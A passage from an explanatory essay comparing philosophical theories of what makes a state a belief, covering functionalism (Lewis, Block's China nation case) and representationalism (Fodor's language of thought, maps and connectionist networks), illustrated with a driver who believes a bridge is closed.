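# How theories of belief identify beliefs: causal role, represented content, interpretation and introspection compared

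## What is a belief, and what must a theory of belief settle?

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has towards anything she takes to be true. The term covers religious faith and considered opinion, but also everyday beliefs, such as that one has a head, that 2 + 2 = 4 or that there is a mug on the desk. People can go for weeks without thinking about most of these things. The philosophical term also doesn't imply the doubt that "I believe the shop is open" suggests in everyday English. Beliefs matter mainly because people use them to explain what other people do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was some in it, and the explanation needs both the desire and the belief.

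The field has no agreed definition of belief. In *Toward a Cognitive Science of Belief*, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer deliberately define it loosely, as any stored or generated information that aids perception, action or cognition. They would be pleased to find this definition wrong, since that would mean the science had become more precise. Philosophers have mostly wanted a more exact account of what makes a state the particular belief it is. Some look to the state's causes and effects. Others look to a representation stored in the mind, to the best overall interpretation of what the person does, or to how things seem to the person herself.

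### Attitude, content and confidence

Most philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state in which someone takes a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A belief's content is what the believer takes to be the case. Other attitudes can have the same content, so one person can hope for what another doubts and a third fears.

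A person can have a belief without thinking about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely comes to him. His belief is occurrent when the thought comes to mind and standing the rest of the time, even while he is asleep. (Many authors call a standing belief a "dispositional belief", which can be confused with dispositionalism, a theory about what all belief is.) People also seem to believe things they have never considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Philosophers call these beliefs tacit when no representation with exactly that content is stored.

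People are also more confident of some things than of others. Decision theorists measure confidence on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and commonly tie the number to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a confidence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. How this number relates to outright belief is unsettled. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may be 99.99 per cent confident that she will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, though she is less confident of that. If that description is right, outright belief is not simply confidence above some level. The dispute over what makes a state a belief has mostly been about outright belief.

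### The driver and the closed bridge

Most of what follows uses one example. A driver reads an email on Monday saying the bridge on her way to work will be closed for a month. On Tuesday she leaves home early, turns off before the river and takes the longer road. When a colleague mentions the bridge, she warns him it is closed. Anyone would say she believes the bridge is closed.

Eric Schwitzgebel introduced a less tidy version of the case in a blog post, *Knowledge Without Belief?* (2006). His driver has read the email but is heading for the closed bridge out of habit. We would say that he has forgotten the closure, and also that he knew about it. Schwitzgebel found that ordinary language gave him little inclination to say either that the driver believes, at that moment, that the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel calls the driver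 Ben and has him make the same mistake two days running. Ben also asks his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning, although his new route would take him past the shop. The forgetful driver is hard to classify because he shows some of the usual signs of belief but not others. The attentive driver shows them all, so she is the better place to begin.

### Three questions about one belief

A full account of what makes it true that someone believes the bridge is closed must settle three matters. A theory can handle one of them well without addressing the others.

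A theory of belief must first settle what makes her a believer at all. An electronic sign on the approach road might light up with the word "closed" when it receives a signal from the bridge. It would register the closure reliably, perhaps more reliably than she does, but few people would say it believes anything. Donald Davidson thought that belief requires language. Fred Dretske required an integrated set of inner systems that track the world, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought that exactly how rich the set must be was largely a question of terminology. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on fairly undemanding views of belief. Disputes about whether animals, infants and language models have beliefs are largely disputes over what makes something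 a believer.

A theory of belief must also say what makes her state a belief and not some other attitude. A resident by the river who hates the traffic may want the bridge to be closed. An engineer may suppose that it is closed, to work out where the cars would go. The driver, the resident and the engineer all have states with the same content. Theories usually separate these states by their roles. Beliefs typically arise from evidence, guide action toward what the person wants, and are treated as settled when she reasons. The attitudes also differ in what counts as a mistake. If the bridge is open, the driver is wrong, while the resident has only failed to get what he wanted and the engineer was never committed to its being closed.

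Some attitudes are closer to belief than these. Michael Bratman describes a person who believes that a ladder is stable but, because a fall would be serious, doesn't take its stability for granted until she has checked it. He would say that she doesn't yet accept what she believes. Scientists may do the reverse when they build their research on a theory without believing it is literally true. So acting on the assumption that P is not obviously the same as believing P, and a theory of belief has to say what distinguishes the two or explain why nothing does.

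Finally, something must make hers the belief that the bridge is closed, rather than the belief that the tunnel is closed or that the ferry is running. These are all beliefs, so whatever distinguishes belief from desire cannot tell them apart. A more detailed description of the state's causes and effects might do so. Alternatively, the content may depend on what the state tracks in the world, or on the function it acquired through evolution or learning. Theories of content disagree about which of these determines a belief's content.

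Stephen Stich carefully separates the three matters in *A Content Theory of Belief*, where he sets out the view that beliefs are sentences inscribed in the brain. If a colleague says, "She believes that the bridge is closed," then on this view the colleague is attributing to her a state that plays the causal role of a belief. The colleague uses the words "the bridge is closed" to specify which belief it is, by matching its content to that of the belief he would express with those words. Attributing any belief to her also presupposes that her psychology is organized so that perception produces beliefs, inference produces new beliefs from old ones, and beliefs and desires together control action. Stich adopted much of this as an analysis of the everyday concept of belief, but he dropped the claim that beliefs are sentences because he saw nothing in common sense that required it. He also left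 open whether anything in people fits the concept. Philosophers who go further and deny that there are any beliefs are called eliminativists.

### What a belief consists in, and how to detect it

A criterion for belief can be constitutive or evidential, and the two are easy to confuse. A constitutive criterion states what it is to have the belief, while an evidential one states only how to detect it.

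Placebo research shows the gap between evidence of a belief and the belief itself. In one kind of study, experimenters give some smokers ordinary cigarettes and others cigarettes without nicotine. They then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not, which lets them separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. A 2015 study of this kind by Gu and colleagues found that believing one was getting nicotine did more for cravings than getting it. The experimenters sort smokers by belief according to what they told them, which is a sensible evidential criterion but no more than that. If a smoker hears that his cigarette contains nicotine but privately suspects a trick, the procedure wrongly counts him as a believer.

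A constitutive criterion leaves no room for that sort of error, because meeting it is all there is to having the belief. It therefore matters whether a proposed criterion is constitutive or only evidence of belief. The driver, for example, acts and is disposed to act as one would expect of someone who thinks the bridge is closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the issue as whether being disposed to act in this way is "tantamount to believing" or merely an outward sign of it. Philosophers who agreed on every observation of her could still disagree about this. If the disposition is a sign, a discovery about what goes on in her head could show that she lacked the belief all along, just as the smoker's suspicion shows that he did. If it is what believing consists in, the same discovery would show only how her brain produces that behaviour.

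Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has caught a particular virus. The answer is an objective fact about her insides, and an observer can often make a very good guess at it from her behaviour, which is a symptom. On the second, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent. One is inclined to reply that it depends on what one is interested in, and it is hard to see what her behaviour would be a symptom of.

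### What each criterion picks out in the driver

Read as constitutive claims, the four criteria direct attention to different things about the driver on Tuesday morning.

A functionalist would say that her belief is the state that the email caused and that now, combined with her wish to be on time, causes her to take the detour and warn her colleague. Anything in her with the right causes and effects would be that belief, whatever it was made of.

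A representationalist would say that she has something stored in her memory that means the bridge is closed, and that she can use it in reasoning and planning. On this view, she kept the belief overnight because she kept the stored item.

Interpretationists identify a person's beliefs by looking at her behavior as a whole. An observer can predict that behavior by assuming that she acts sensibly on what she believes and wants, a method Dennett calls the intentional stance. If the best interpretation of her behavior includes the belief that the bridge is closed, then she has that belief.

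Someone who favours the introspective criterion would start from the believer's own point of view. When she considers whether the bridge is closed, it seems to her that it is. Declan Smithies holds a view of this kind. He takes believing to be either feeling conviction or being disposed to feel it, so she can still believe that the bridge is closed when she is no longer thinking about it.

### Which criteria can go together

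The four are not strict rivals, since an author can use one to answer one of the three questions and another to answer the next. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of representationalism, did just this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, his account has two parts, which one can write as follows:

X believes that P if and only if X has a mental representation that plays the belief role in X's mental life and means that P.

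Clause (i) specifies the functional role, which separates belief from desire. If the same representation played the role of a desire, the driver would want the bridge to be closed. Philosophers often say that a representation playing the belief role is in the person's "belief box", but the phrase is a placeholder for a role that psychology has not yet fully described. Clause (ii) separates the belief about the bridge from the belief about the tunnel. Most later representationalists have kept both parts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, call their theory psychofunctional as well as representational, meaning that they take the belief role from scientific psychology rather than common sense. Schwitzgebel (2023), who opposes representationalism, also defines it in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* as the view that a person believes when the right kind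 of content plays the right kind of causal role.

Dennett instead combines functional role with interpretation. He can agree with Fodor that the driver's belief came from reading the email and that, together with her desire to get to work, it explains the detour. But an interpretationist has to treat the states that play these roles as posits, attributed to her to make sense of what she does, and there need not be a separate item in her head for each.

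Dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and perhaps feel as believers of it do, is also close to functionalism. It can be seen as a version of functionalism that defines a belief only by its effects, not its causes. The match is imperfect because Gilbert Ryle, an early source for the view, did not think that a disposition causes the behaviour that manifests it. Besides the driver's outward behaviour, many recent dispositionalists include private reactions, such as confidence that the bridge is closed or surprise at seeing cars cross it. Smithies includes felt conviction but not behaviour.

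Some of these views cannot be combined, although they overlap. Fodor and Dennett both accept that beliefs have a functional role, and a dispositionalist can accept that human brains contain many representations. But the dispositionalist denies that believing consists in having those representations. On his view, they matter only because, and only so far as, they produce the right pattern of action and response, so a creature that had the pattern without the representations would believe just as much as the driver does. A representationalist like Fodor denies that such a creature would have beliefs.

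## Is a belief defined by its causes and effects?

Functionalism grew out of the failure of behaviourism, which also tried to define mental states by what they do. Behaviourists identified a mental state with a disposition to act in certain ways in certain situations. On this view, believing that the bridge is closed would be a disposition to turn off before the river, warn colleagues and so on. An observer can describe such behaviour without mentioning minds, so this definition would have explained belief in terms that are not themselves puzzling.

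In 1957 Roderick Chisholm set out the standard objection, that a belief doesn't lead to any particular behaviour on its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep the rain off. The driver takes the detour only because she wants to get to work and thinks the longer road goes there. If she wanted an excuse to be late, she might hold the same belief and drive straight to the bridge. A behaviourist can add such conditions to his definition, but then he is defining belief in terms of desires and other beliefs.

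Defining desire first doesn't solve the behaviourist's problem. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block points out that wanting a goal can't be the disposition to do whatever leads to it, because a person may not know what leads to it. So the behaviourist can't define either belief or desire without the other.

### Lewis's method

David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, found a way to define them both at once. He begins with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names before, but they can follow the story because it gives each name a role. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that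 X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis suggests that words for mental states work like the detective's names. Their story is common-sense psychology, meaning the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. He includes only platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, because he wants them to fix the meanings of shared words.

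A toy theory of the closed bridge shows the steps. Suppose that common sense contained only this:

Reading the notice causes the belief that the bridge is closed, and that belief together with the wish to cross causes taking the ferry.

Replace each term for a mental state with a variable:

Reading the notice causes x, and x together with y causes taking the ferry.

Then add quantifiers, which say that there are such states:

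∃x ∃y (reading the notice causes x, and x together with y causes taking the ferry)

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Philosophers call the result the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, and it yields a definition of the belief:

Causal-role theories define a belief by its causes and effects. On such a theory, for example, a person believes that the bridge is closed if and only if they are in a state that is caused by reading the notice and that, together with some second state, causes taking the ferry. The definition specifies both states only by these causal relations.

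Changing the ending to "S is in y" gives the definition of the wish to cross. Neither definition contains the word "belief" or "wish".

This answers Chisholm. Suppose a man has read the notice but stays at home because he has no wish to cross. A behaviourist who equated the belief with a disposition to take the ferry would have to say that the man lacks the belief. On Lewis's approach he has it, because he is in x, the state that leads people to take the ferry when they are also in y. The definition of belief still mentions desire, but identifies it only by its place in the causal pattern.

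Two clauses are far too few, because more than one pair of states could fit them. Reading the notice might also make people annoyed with the council, and annoyance together with the wish to cross might also send them to the ferry. Lewis thinks the terms would then name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. We can fix this by adding clauses, such as that seeing the barrier also causes x, and that x together with z, a wish to be helpful, causes people to say "It's closed" when a colleague asks. But z then needs clauses of its own, and the theory grows until it includes all of common-sense psychology. For Lewis, it is enough if the states satisfy most of its platitudes.

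He also doesn't need a separate variable for each thing people believe. He treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers, so the platitudes can generalise over propositions. Philosophers also disagree about what relates someone's inner state to the proposition about the bridge rather than to one about the tunnel.

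Block doubts that the mental words can be removed so easily. Someone who defines pain as the cause of worry, and worry as the effect of pain, needn't accept that pain is merely the cause of *something*. He also imagines a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch". Damage to the skin puts the machine into one state, which plays the tape and causes a second state, which wrinkles the brow. The machine satisfies a simple theory of pain but feels nothing. Functionalism's "bold hypothesis", as Block calls it, is that some richer theory describes a pattern that nothing could satisfy without having the mental state.

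### The causes and effects that matter

Functionalists about belief often don't spell out the causal role in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that they commonly have in mind. One is inference. If the driver reflects that the bridge is closed, and that the ferry will be full if it is, she will typically come to believe that the ferry will be full. Another is perception, since looking at a barrier in good light typically causes the belief that there is a barrier. The third is between belief and action, as someone who wants to get to work and believes that the longer road will get her there will typically form the intention to take it, unless she wants something else more. The fourth is between belief and assertion, since believing something typically leads to asserting it in conditions that favour sincerity.

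The word "typically" matters in all four, because the driver may distrust the premises, see the barrier through fog or have reasons to lie to her colleague. A functionalist who did not allow for such exceptions would face counterexamples similar to Chisholm's.

According to the encyclopedia, Brian Loar is a notable exception to the general vagueness about functional relationships. In 1981 he spelled them out, giving perception and action more weight than inference and assertion. This weighting has some merit. Inference connects beliefs only with other beliefs, so it can't by itself tie the pattern to anything outside the mind, and an account that relied heavily on assertion would have difficulty with believers who don't speak.

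Some philosophers, called normativists, think that a list of typical effects is not enough to define belief. Nick Zangwill holds that part of the essence of belief is that someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, *should* believe Q. A functionalist claims only that she usually will. If she doesn't, a normativist would say she has made a mistake, while a functionalist would say only that her case is untypical. The two views are compatible, though, because normativism gives just one necessary condition for belief, and functionalism could supply the rest.

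### Common sense or scientific psychology

Lewis takes the role of belief from common knowledge about the mind. Psychofunctionalists, among whom Block counts Jerry Fodor, Hilary Putnam and Gilbert Harman, take it from scientific psychology. They can use the same method of variables and quantifiers, but they apply it to a theory that most people don't know. The choice can change whether a system built very differently from humans counts as having beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) therefore say in *AI Wellbeing* that functionalism can't settle whether such a system has beliefs until someone specifies the role.

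Block argues that common sense is the wrong place to look for the causes and effects that define a belief. He imagines that surgeons routinely remove people's brains for cleaning, while radio links keep each brain connected to its body. Occasionally an accident destroys the body during the cleaning. The brain might still receive signals from sense organs, but it could no longer move anything, so the platitudes connecting mind and behaviour would not be true of it. Yet it might have nearly all the beliefs it had before. A psychofunctionalist can allow for this by counting nerve impulses rather than bodily movements as outputs, whereas the common-sense platitudes don't specify where a mind's outputs begin.

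A simple argument for psychofunctionalism is that psychology's job is to discover what mental states are, and it describes them by their causal relations. Block replies that the same reasoning fails in physics. If we describe protons only by their lawlike relations to other particles and replace all the names with variables, the description fits antiprotons equally well, even though the two are different and annihilate each other when they meet. A psychofunctionalist may answer that mental states, unlike particles, consist in their causal relations, which may well be true but is what the argument was meant to establish.

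### The role and the state that fills it

Functionalists also disagree about whether a belief is the role or the state that fills it. Lewis argues that it is the state, because a belief is by definition whatever state occupies a certain causal role. If physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, it follows by logic alone that the belief is that neural state. No one needs to add the identity as an extra hypothesis for the sake of simplicity, just as the guests needed no extra hypothesis to conclude that X was Plum.

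The state has this role only because of the causal laws, so Lewis says in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* that it has the role "accidentally". If the laws had been different, the same neural state might have had a different role, and then it would not have been the belief. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis therefore calls mental states contingently identical to neural states. He adds that he doesn't know whether he is a "functionalist", since people use the term in so many ways.

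Other functionalists identify the belief with the property of being in *some* state that fills the role, mainly because very different physical states could fill it. Suppose a Martian with no neurons also reads the notice and takes the ferry. On the role view, the driver and the Martian share the property of believing the bridge is closed. For Lewis, the belief is one physical state in humans and another in Martians. Both sides can agree that the driver and the Martian believe the same thing, so the difference matters little for deciding who has which beliefs. It matters more when someone's inner state no longer has its usual causes and effects.

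### The nation of China

Block's best-known objection is that the right causal organisation could exist without a mind. He imagines a machine table that describes a person completely. The table is a list of instructions of the form "if you are in this state and receive this input, produce that output and go into that state". The government of China agrees to run it for an hour. A billion citizens receive two-way radios that link them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display a letter showing the current state. Each citizen has one small task. One of them, for example, presses output button 191 and changes the letter to M when the letter is G and input 17 arrives. Block thinks an hour is long enough because what matters is how the system would respond to any input, including the many that never arrive.

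If the table describes the driver, the artificial body will take the detour and warn the colleague. Most people hesitate to say that this gives the nation a mind. The system's slowness doesn't seem to explain their hesitation, since Block can imagine meeting intelligent beings so slow that we could talk with them only by time-lapse photography.

The Churchlands replied that a billion people would be far too few. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), they put the number at 10 to the power of 30,000,000 or more, a population no one can comprehend. If that is right, an intuition about a billion people with radios is little evidence about the system that functionalists would count as having a mind. The reply is less clearly effective against a later version of Block's case, in which little men carry out the basic operations of human psychology, such as comparing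 two items or fetching one from a list, rather than single lines of a machine table.

Block mainly doubts functionalism about experience, and he concedes that the theory is more plausible for belief. Two people could conceivably be functionally alike even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. It is much harder to imagine two functionally identical people, one of whom believes P and denies Q while the other believes Q and denies P, because the difference would surely show in what they were disposed to do. And if scientific psychology identified remembering something with storing a sentence-like item, we would have reason to say that a system run by little men remembers something when one of them stores the item. The nation of China is therefore a serious problem for functionalism about pain, but a much smaller one for psychofunctionalism about belief.

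Belief and feeling are hard to keep entirely separate. Suppose the system copies someone with a headache. It should share her belief that she has a headache, although on Block's view it may feel nothing. If it feels nothing, and nobody can be wrong about being in pain, the system can't have that belief even though it is in a state with the right role. Functionalism would then be wrong about belief as well. Block avoids this conclusion by denying that people are infallible about their pains. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, rejects the set-up because he holds that to be in pain is to feel pain, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels.

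### Admitting too much or too little

Block uses the case to pose a dilemma. He calls a theory liberal if it credits things with mental states they don't have, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that do have them. The nation of China case suggests that common-sense functionalism is too liberal. Psychofunctionalism can avoid this by requiring an inner organisation like ours, but then it becomes chauvinist. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and study our novels and philosophy journals, as we study theirs. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently inside, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on computation. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the Martians don't believe their own scientific results.

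This half of the dilemma applies directly to belief. A psychofunctionalist might hope for a universal psychology that covers both humans and Martians. Block allows that one may be possible, but psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to study, and so judge which creatures have minds. A common-sense functionalist can readily say that Martians have beliefs. She can keep her theory of belief if she also accepts that the nation of China believes things without feeling anything, a consequence that some will find acceptable.

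A functionalist still has to describe the inputs and outputs. The toy theory described them in mental terms, since reading a notice is a mental act, and so is taking a ferry on purpose. To define belief in non-mental terms, a functionalist would have to refer instead to patterns of light and movements of limbs. But we can easily imagine an intelligent creature shaped like a snake, with no limbs, and a person with terrible burns might communicate only through her brain waves, in Morse code. If the functionalist says only that there are *some* inputs and outputs, without saying what they are like, her theory will attribute beliefs to far too many things. A wealthy sheik could arrange the economy of Bolivia so that its credits, debits and growth rates matched his own mental states, and Bolivia's economy would then have beliefs. Block doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude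 the economy and general enough to include every believer. He doesn't think this refutes functionalism, but he thinks functionalists need to provide such a description.

### When a state doesn't do its usual job

In the examples so far, the believer's state has had the right causes and effects. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis describes a madman whose pain does not play the usual role of pain. Lewis argues that the madman is still in pain because he is in the state that plays that role in most members of his kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applies the idea to belief, using the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If the state behaves differently in one calculator because of a manufacturing defect, we would still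 say that this calculator has the number in register 17. Likewise, if the state that makes most people take the longer road makes one driver go straight to the bridge, she may still believe that the bridge is closed.

Lewis admits that his account has a drawback. It makes a person's beliefs depend partly on how other people work, when they seem to be a matter of what is going on in her. He calls his position a compromise, because the state is inside her and exceptions are possible, but most cases can't be exceptions. He also accepts that if it is unclear which kind she belongs to, her beliefs may be indeterminate.

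Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) illustrates the problem with a man in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's view, he is in pain. If someone killed most of the population, the state would typically play the role of hunger, and the man would no longer be in pain, even though nothing in him had changed. Killing people could change the driver's beliefs in the same way. Lewis has a partial defence because he counts some merely possible counterparts of a kind's actual members as members too, and killing people doesn't remove those. How much this helps depends on which possible people count.

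Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more general difficulty. If beliefs are identified by the roles that states typically play in a large population, an interpreter can swap one person's states around without changing what is typical. Elliott argues that anyone could then count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. He doesn't offer this as a reason to give up Lewis's kind of functionalism, but it suggests that typicality alone can't settle what someone believes. A defender would need to say more about how this particular driver's states constrain what she believes.

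### If nothing fills the role

Lewis's method allows for the discovery that nobody believes anything. If no three people did what the detective described, or anything close to it, then X, Y and Z do not exist. Similarly, if no states in people come close to satisfying the platitudes of common-sense psychology, the word "belief" names nothing. Because Lewis defines mental words together, the others, such as "desire" and "pain", would name nothing either.

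Eliminativists think that common-sense psychology is a pre-scientific theory, like old theories of the heavens, and expect psychology and neuroscience to replace it. Paul Churchland defended this view in 1981 and Stephen Stich in a 1983 book, though Stich later moderated his position. If they are right, beliefs don't exist, just as celestial spheres and phlogiston don't. People might still say that a driver believes the bridge is closed, as they say that the sun goes down, but strictly speaking it would be false.

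The reply that nobody can consistently believe that there are no beliefs assumes that anyone who asserts something must believe it, which is part of the common-sense theory under attack. A better reply is that the word "belief" may not get its meaning from a theory at all. Lewis himself calls the story of someone inventing mental terms to explain behaviour a myth. His working hypothesis, which he says he hasn't tested, is that the terms mean what they would mean if the story were true. If the hypothesis is wrong, large errors in common-sense psychology needn't show that there are no beliefs, just as people's mistake in thinking that whales were fish didn't show that there were no whales.

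Even someone who accepts the hypothesis can resist the eliminativist's conclusion by allowing for small errors. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, he has still identified the murderers. Lewis holds that the terms of a slightly mistaken theory name whatever comes nearest to fitting it, provided one candidate is nearest and near enough. He concedes that the notion of a near fit is hard to analyse. Suppose one state makes the driver take the detour and a separate state makes her tell her colleague that the bridge is closed. If the state behind the detour satisfied many more of the platitudes, it could be the belief, and common sense would need only a correction. If the two states fitted equally well, neither would be the belief under Lewis's rule.

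## Does believing require a representation stored in the mind?

Functionalists can leave open what kind of state plays the role of a belief. Representationalists think it has to be a representation, an item in the mind that means something and can be true or false. In the version Jerry Fodor made famous in 1975, these representations are sentences in an inner language called the language of thought, or Mentalese. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that the view's supporters mean this literally. Some physical state of the driver's brain would have parts that work as words do, with one standing for the bridge and another for being closed, though nobody expects these parts to be English words.

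The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer produces a sentence in its machine language meaning that A1 holds 4. If column B is set to double column A, the computer then produces another sentence meaning that B1 holds 8. Fodor thinks that people reason similarly. Suppose the driver has one mental sentence meaning that the bridge is closed and another meaning that if the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full. A mechanical process can respond to the form of these sentences and produce a third, meaning that the ferry will be full, and it needn't understand any of them. With well-chosen rules, the process will lead from truths to truths. Fodor uses this to explain how a physical thing can reason sensibly.

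Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, rejects all four commitments he attributes to the strongest form of the view that believing requires a stored representation. The first is that, in standard cases, a person who believes P has a representation with the content P. The second is that this representation is almost always either fully present or absent. The third is that beliefs and desires cause actions because of their particular contents. The fourth is that each action comes from a specific set of beliefs and desires, not from others that mean nearly the same.

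### The belief box

Stephen Schiffer introduced the image of a belief box in 1981, and Fodor developed it. On this picture, the same mental sentence can be in one person's belief box and another's desire box, which would explain why anyone who can believe that the bridge is closed can also doubt it, hope for it or fear it.

The image was not meant to describe storage, but it suggests that a person keeps all her beliefs in one place. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike it for this reason, because they think that people keep their beliefs in several separate stores, which may contradict one another. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. If he kept these beliefs in different stores and never used them together, he had no occasion to notice the conflict.

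### Why think that thoughts have parts?

Fodor's best-known arguments start from what people are able to think. One of them concerns productivity, the capacity to think an unlimited number of new thoughts:

1. Someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without any limit in principle.
2. A finite mind can't contain a separate ready-made state for each of these thoughts.
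3. The best explanation is that people combine a limited stock of mental words by rules that they can apply repeatedly.
4. So people probably think with representations that have reusable parts.

Critics can question the first step. Nobody ever thinks more than a finite number of thoughts, and the unlimited capacity may be a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation. The argument from systematicity avoids this problem because it concerns only how a person's abilities are connected:

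1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. If the two thoughts are mental sentences made of the same words in a different order, this is what we should expect.
3. If they are separate states with no parts in common, it is a coincidence.
4. So thoughts probably have parts that people can rearrange.

*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs Fodor's first step, the claim that thought is systematic, as an argument from language. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it normally conveys. Some philosophers reply that Fodor exaggerates how systematic thought is. Others explain its systematicity differently, suggesting for instance that creatures that have to keep track of objects and their changing properties might need systematic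 thought to survive, whatever form their representations take. This would explain why systematic thought is useful to such creatures, but not how their minds achieve it.

Both arguments are about which thoughts a person can have. They give some reason to believe people think with structured representations, but they don't show that the driver stores a separate sentence for each of her beliefs.

The argument from opacity is more directly about belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is weak, without knowing that they are the same man. Belief reports are opaque, meaning that replacing one name with another name for the same person can make a true report false.

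1. Lois believes that Superman is strong and doesn't believe that Clark Kent is strong.
2. Superman is Clark Kent, so the man and the property in question are the same in both cases.
3. Something besides the man and the property must therefore distinguish believing the one from believing the other.
4. Two mental names for one man, which Lois doesn't know to be names for the same man, would explain the difference.
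5. So beliefs probably involve representations, whose form matters as well as what they stand for.

Rey's *Language of thought* (1998) lists a closely related feature of thought among the facts that an inner language is supposed to explain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that a dispositionalist can only report that Lois is disposed to treat "the two men" differently, which is what needs explaining. Schwitzgebel has treated people like Lois as in-between cases, who in a way believe that Clark Kent is strong and in a way don't.

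The argument also raises a problem for representationalists. If the meaning of a mental sentence depended only on which man and which property it stood for, Lois's sentence about Superman would also mean that Clark Kent is strong, and by Fodor's definition she would believe that he is. To avoid this, a representationalist has to distinguish meanings more finely or let the form of the sentence help determine which belief she has.

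### Sentences, maps and networks

Even if thoughts have parts, the parts needn't work like words. Maps are systematic too, since anyone who can draw a river north of a mountain can draw the mountain north of the river. They are also productive, since one can make endlessly many maps from a few symbols. Several philosophers, including Lewis, have suggested that beliefs are more like maps than sentences.

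The main attraction of treating beliefs as map-like is that one change can update many of them without separate inferences. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker's mental map puts a peak 15 km, a hut 18 km and the coast 60 km north of a river, with an oasis due west of the peak. She then learns that the peak is really 20 km north of the river, and moves it on her map. The map now puts the peak 40 km from the coast instead of 45, and the hut further south than the peak instead of further north. The route from the oasis to the peak now runs slightly north of east instead of due east.

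If she had stored sentences instead, changing "The peak is 15 km north of the river" would leave "The peak is 45 km from the coast" as it was. She would need a further inference to correct it, and another for the hut. People seem to update many beliefs at once without effort, which favours maps. But they sometimes fail to, and go on holding inconsistent beliefs. Stored sentences can easily contradict each other, whereas a single map can't put the peak in two places, so someone with inconsistent beliefs would need several maps.

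Vague and logically complex beliefs are also hard to represent on a map. A person can believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without having any view about their number or shape, but it is hard to draw lakes without showing a particular number and shape. It is harder still to draw the belief that if the singer is ill, either someone else will sing or the concert won't take place, partly because the negation of a map isn't itself a map.

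Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units, or nodes, that pass activity to one another through connections of different strengths. The network can represent something by a pattern of activity across many nodes, and no single node has to stand for a word. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such networks leave systematicity unexplained. One can build a network that can represent both John loving Mary and Mary loving John, but one can just as well build a network that can represent only the first. So the fact that a mind is a network doesn't explain why all the minds we know of are systematic. If a connectionist adds structured symbols to explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn think she has only described how a brain implements a language of thought.

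According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some connectionists reply that a pattern of activity can have structure even if its constituents are not literally pieces of it, in the way that "John" is a piece of "John ran". The network can recover the constituents by further computation and carry out operations that depend on them. Murat Aydede accepts this but suggests that such a network might still have a language of thought in an unfamiliar physical form, which makes the dispute partly about what to call a language.

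A representationalist can accept more than one format of mental representation. Fodor himself suggested that people use images alongside mental sentences, and cognitive scientists commonly assume several formats. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that representationalism becomes more plausible once we recognise that beliefs are stored in varied formats. This seems right, but it means that evidence against mental sentences would not refute representationalism itself.

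### Zebras, planets and beer

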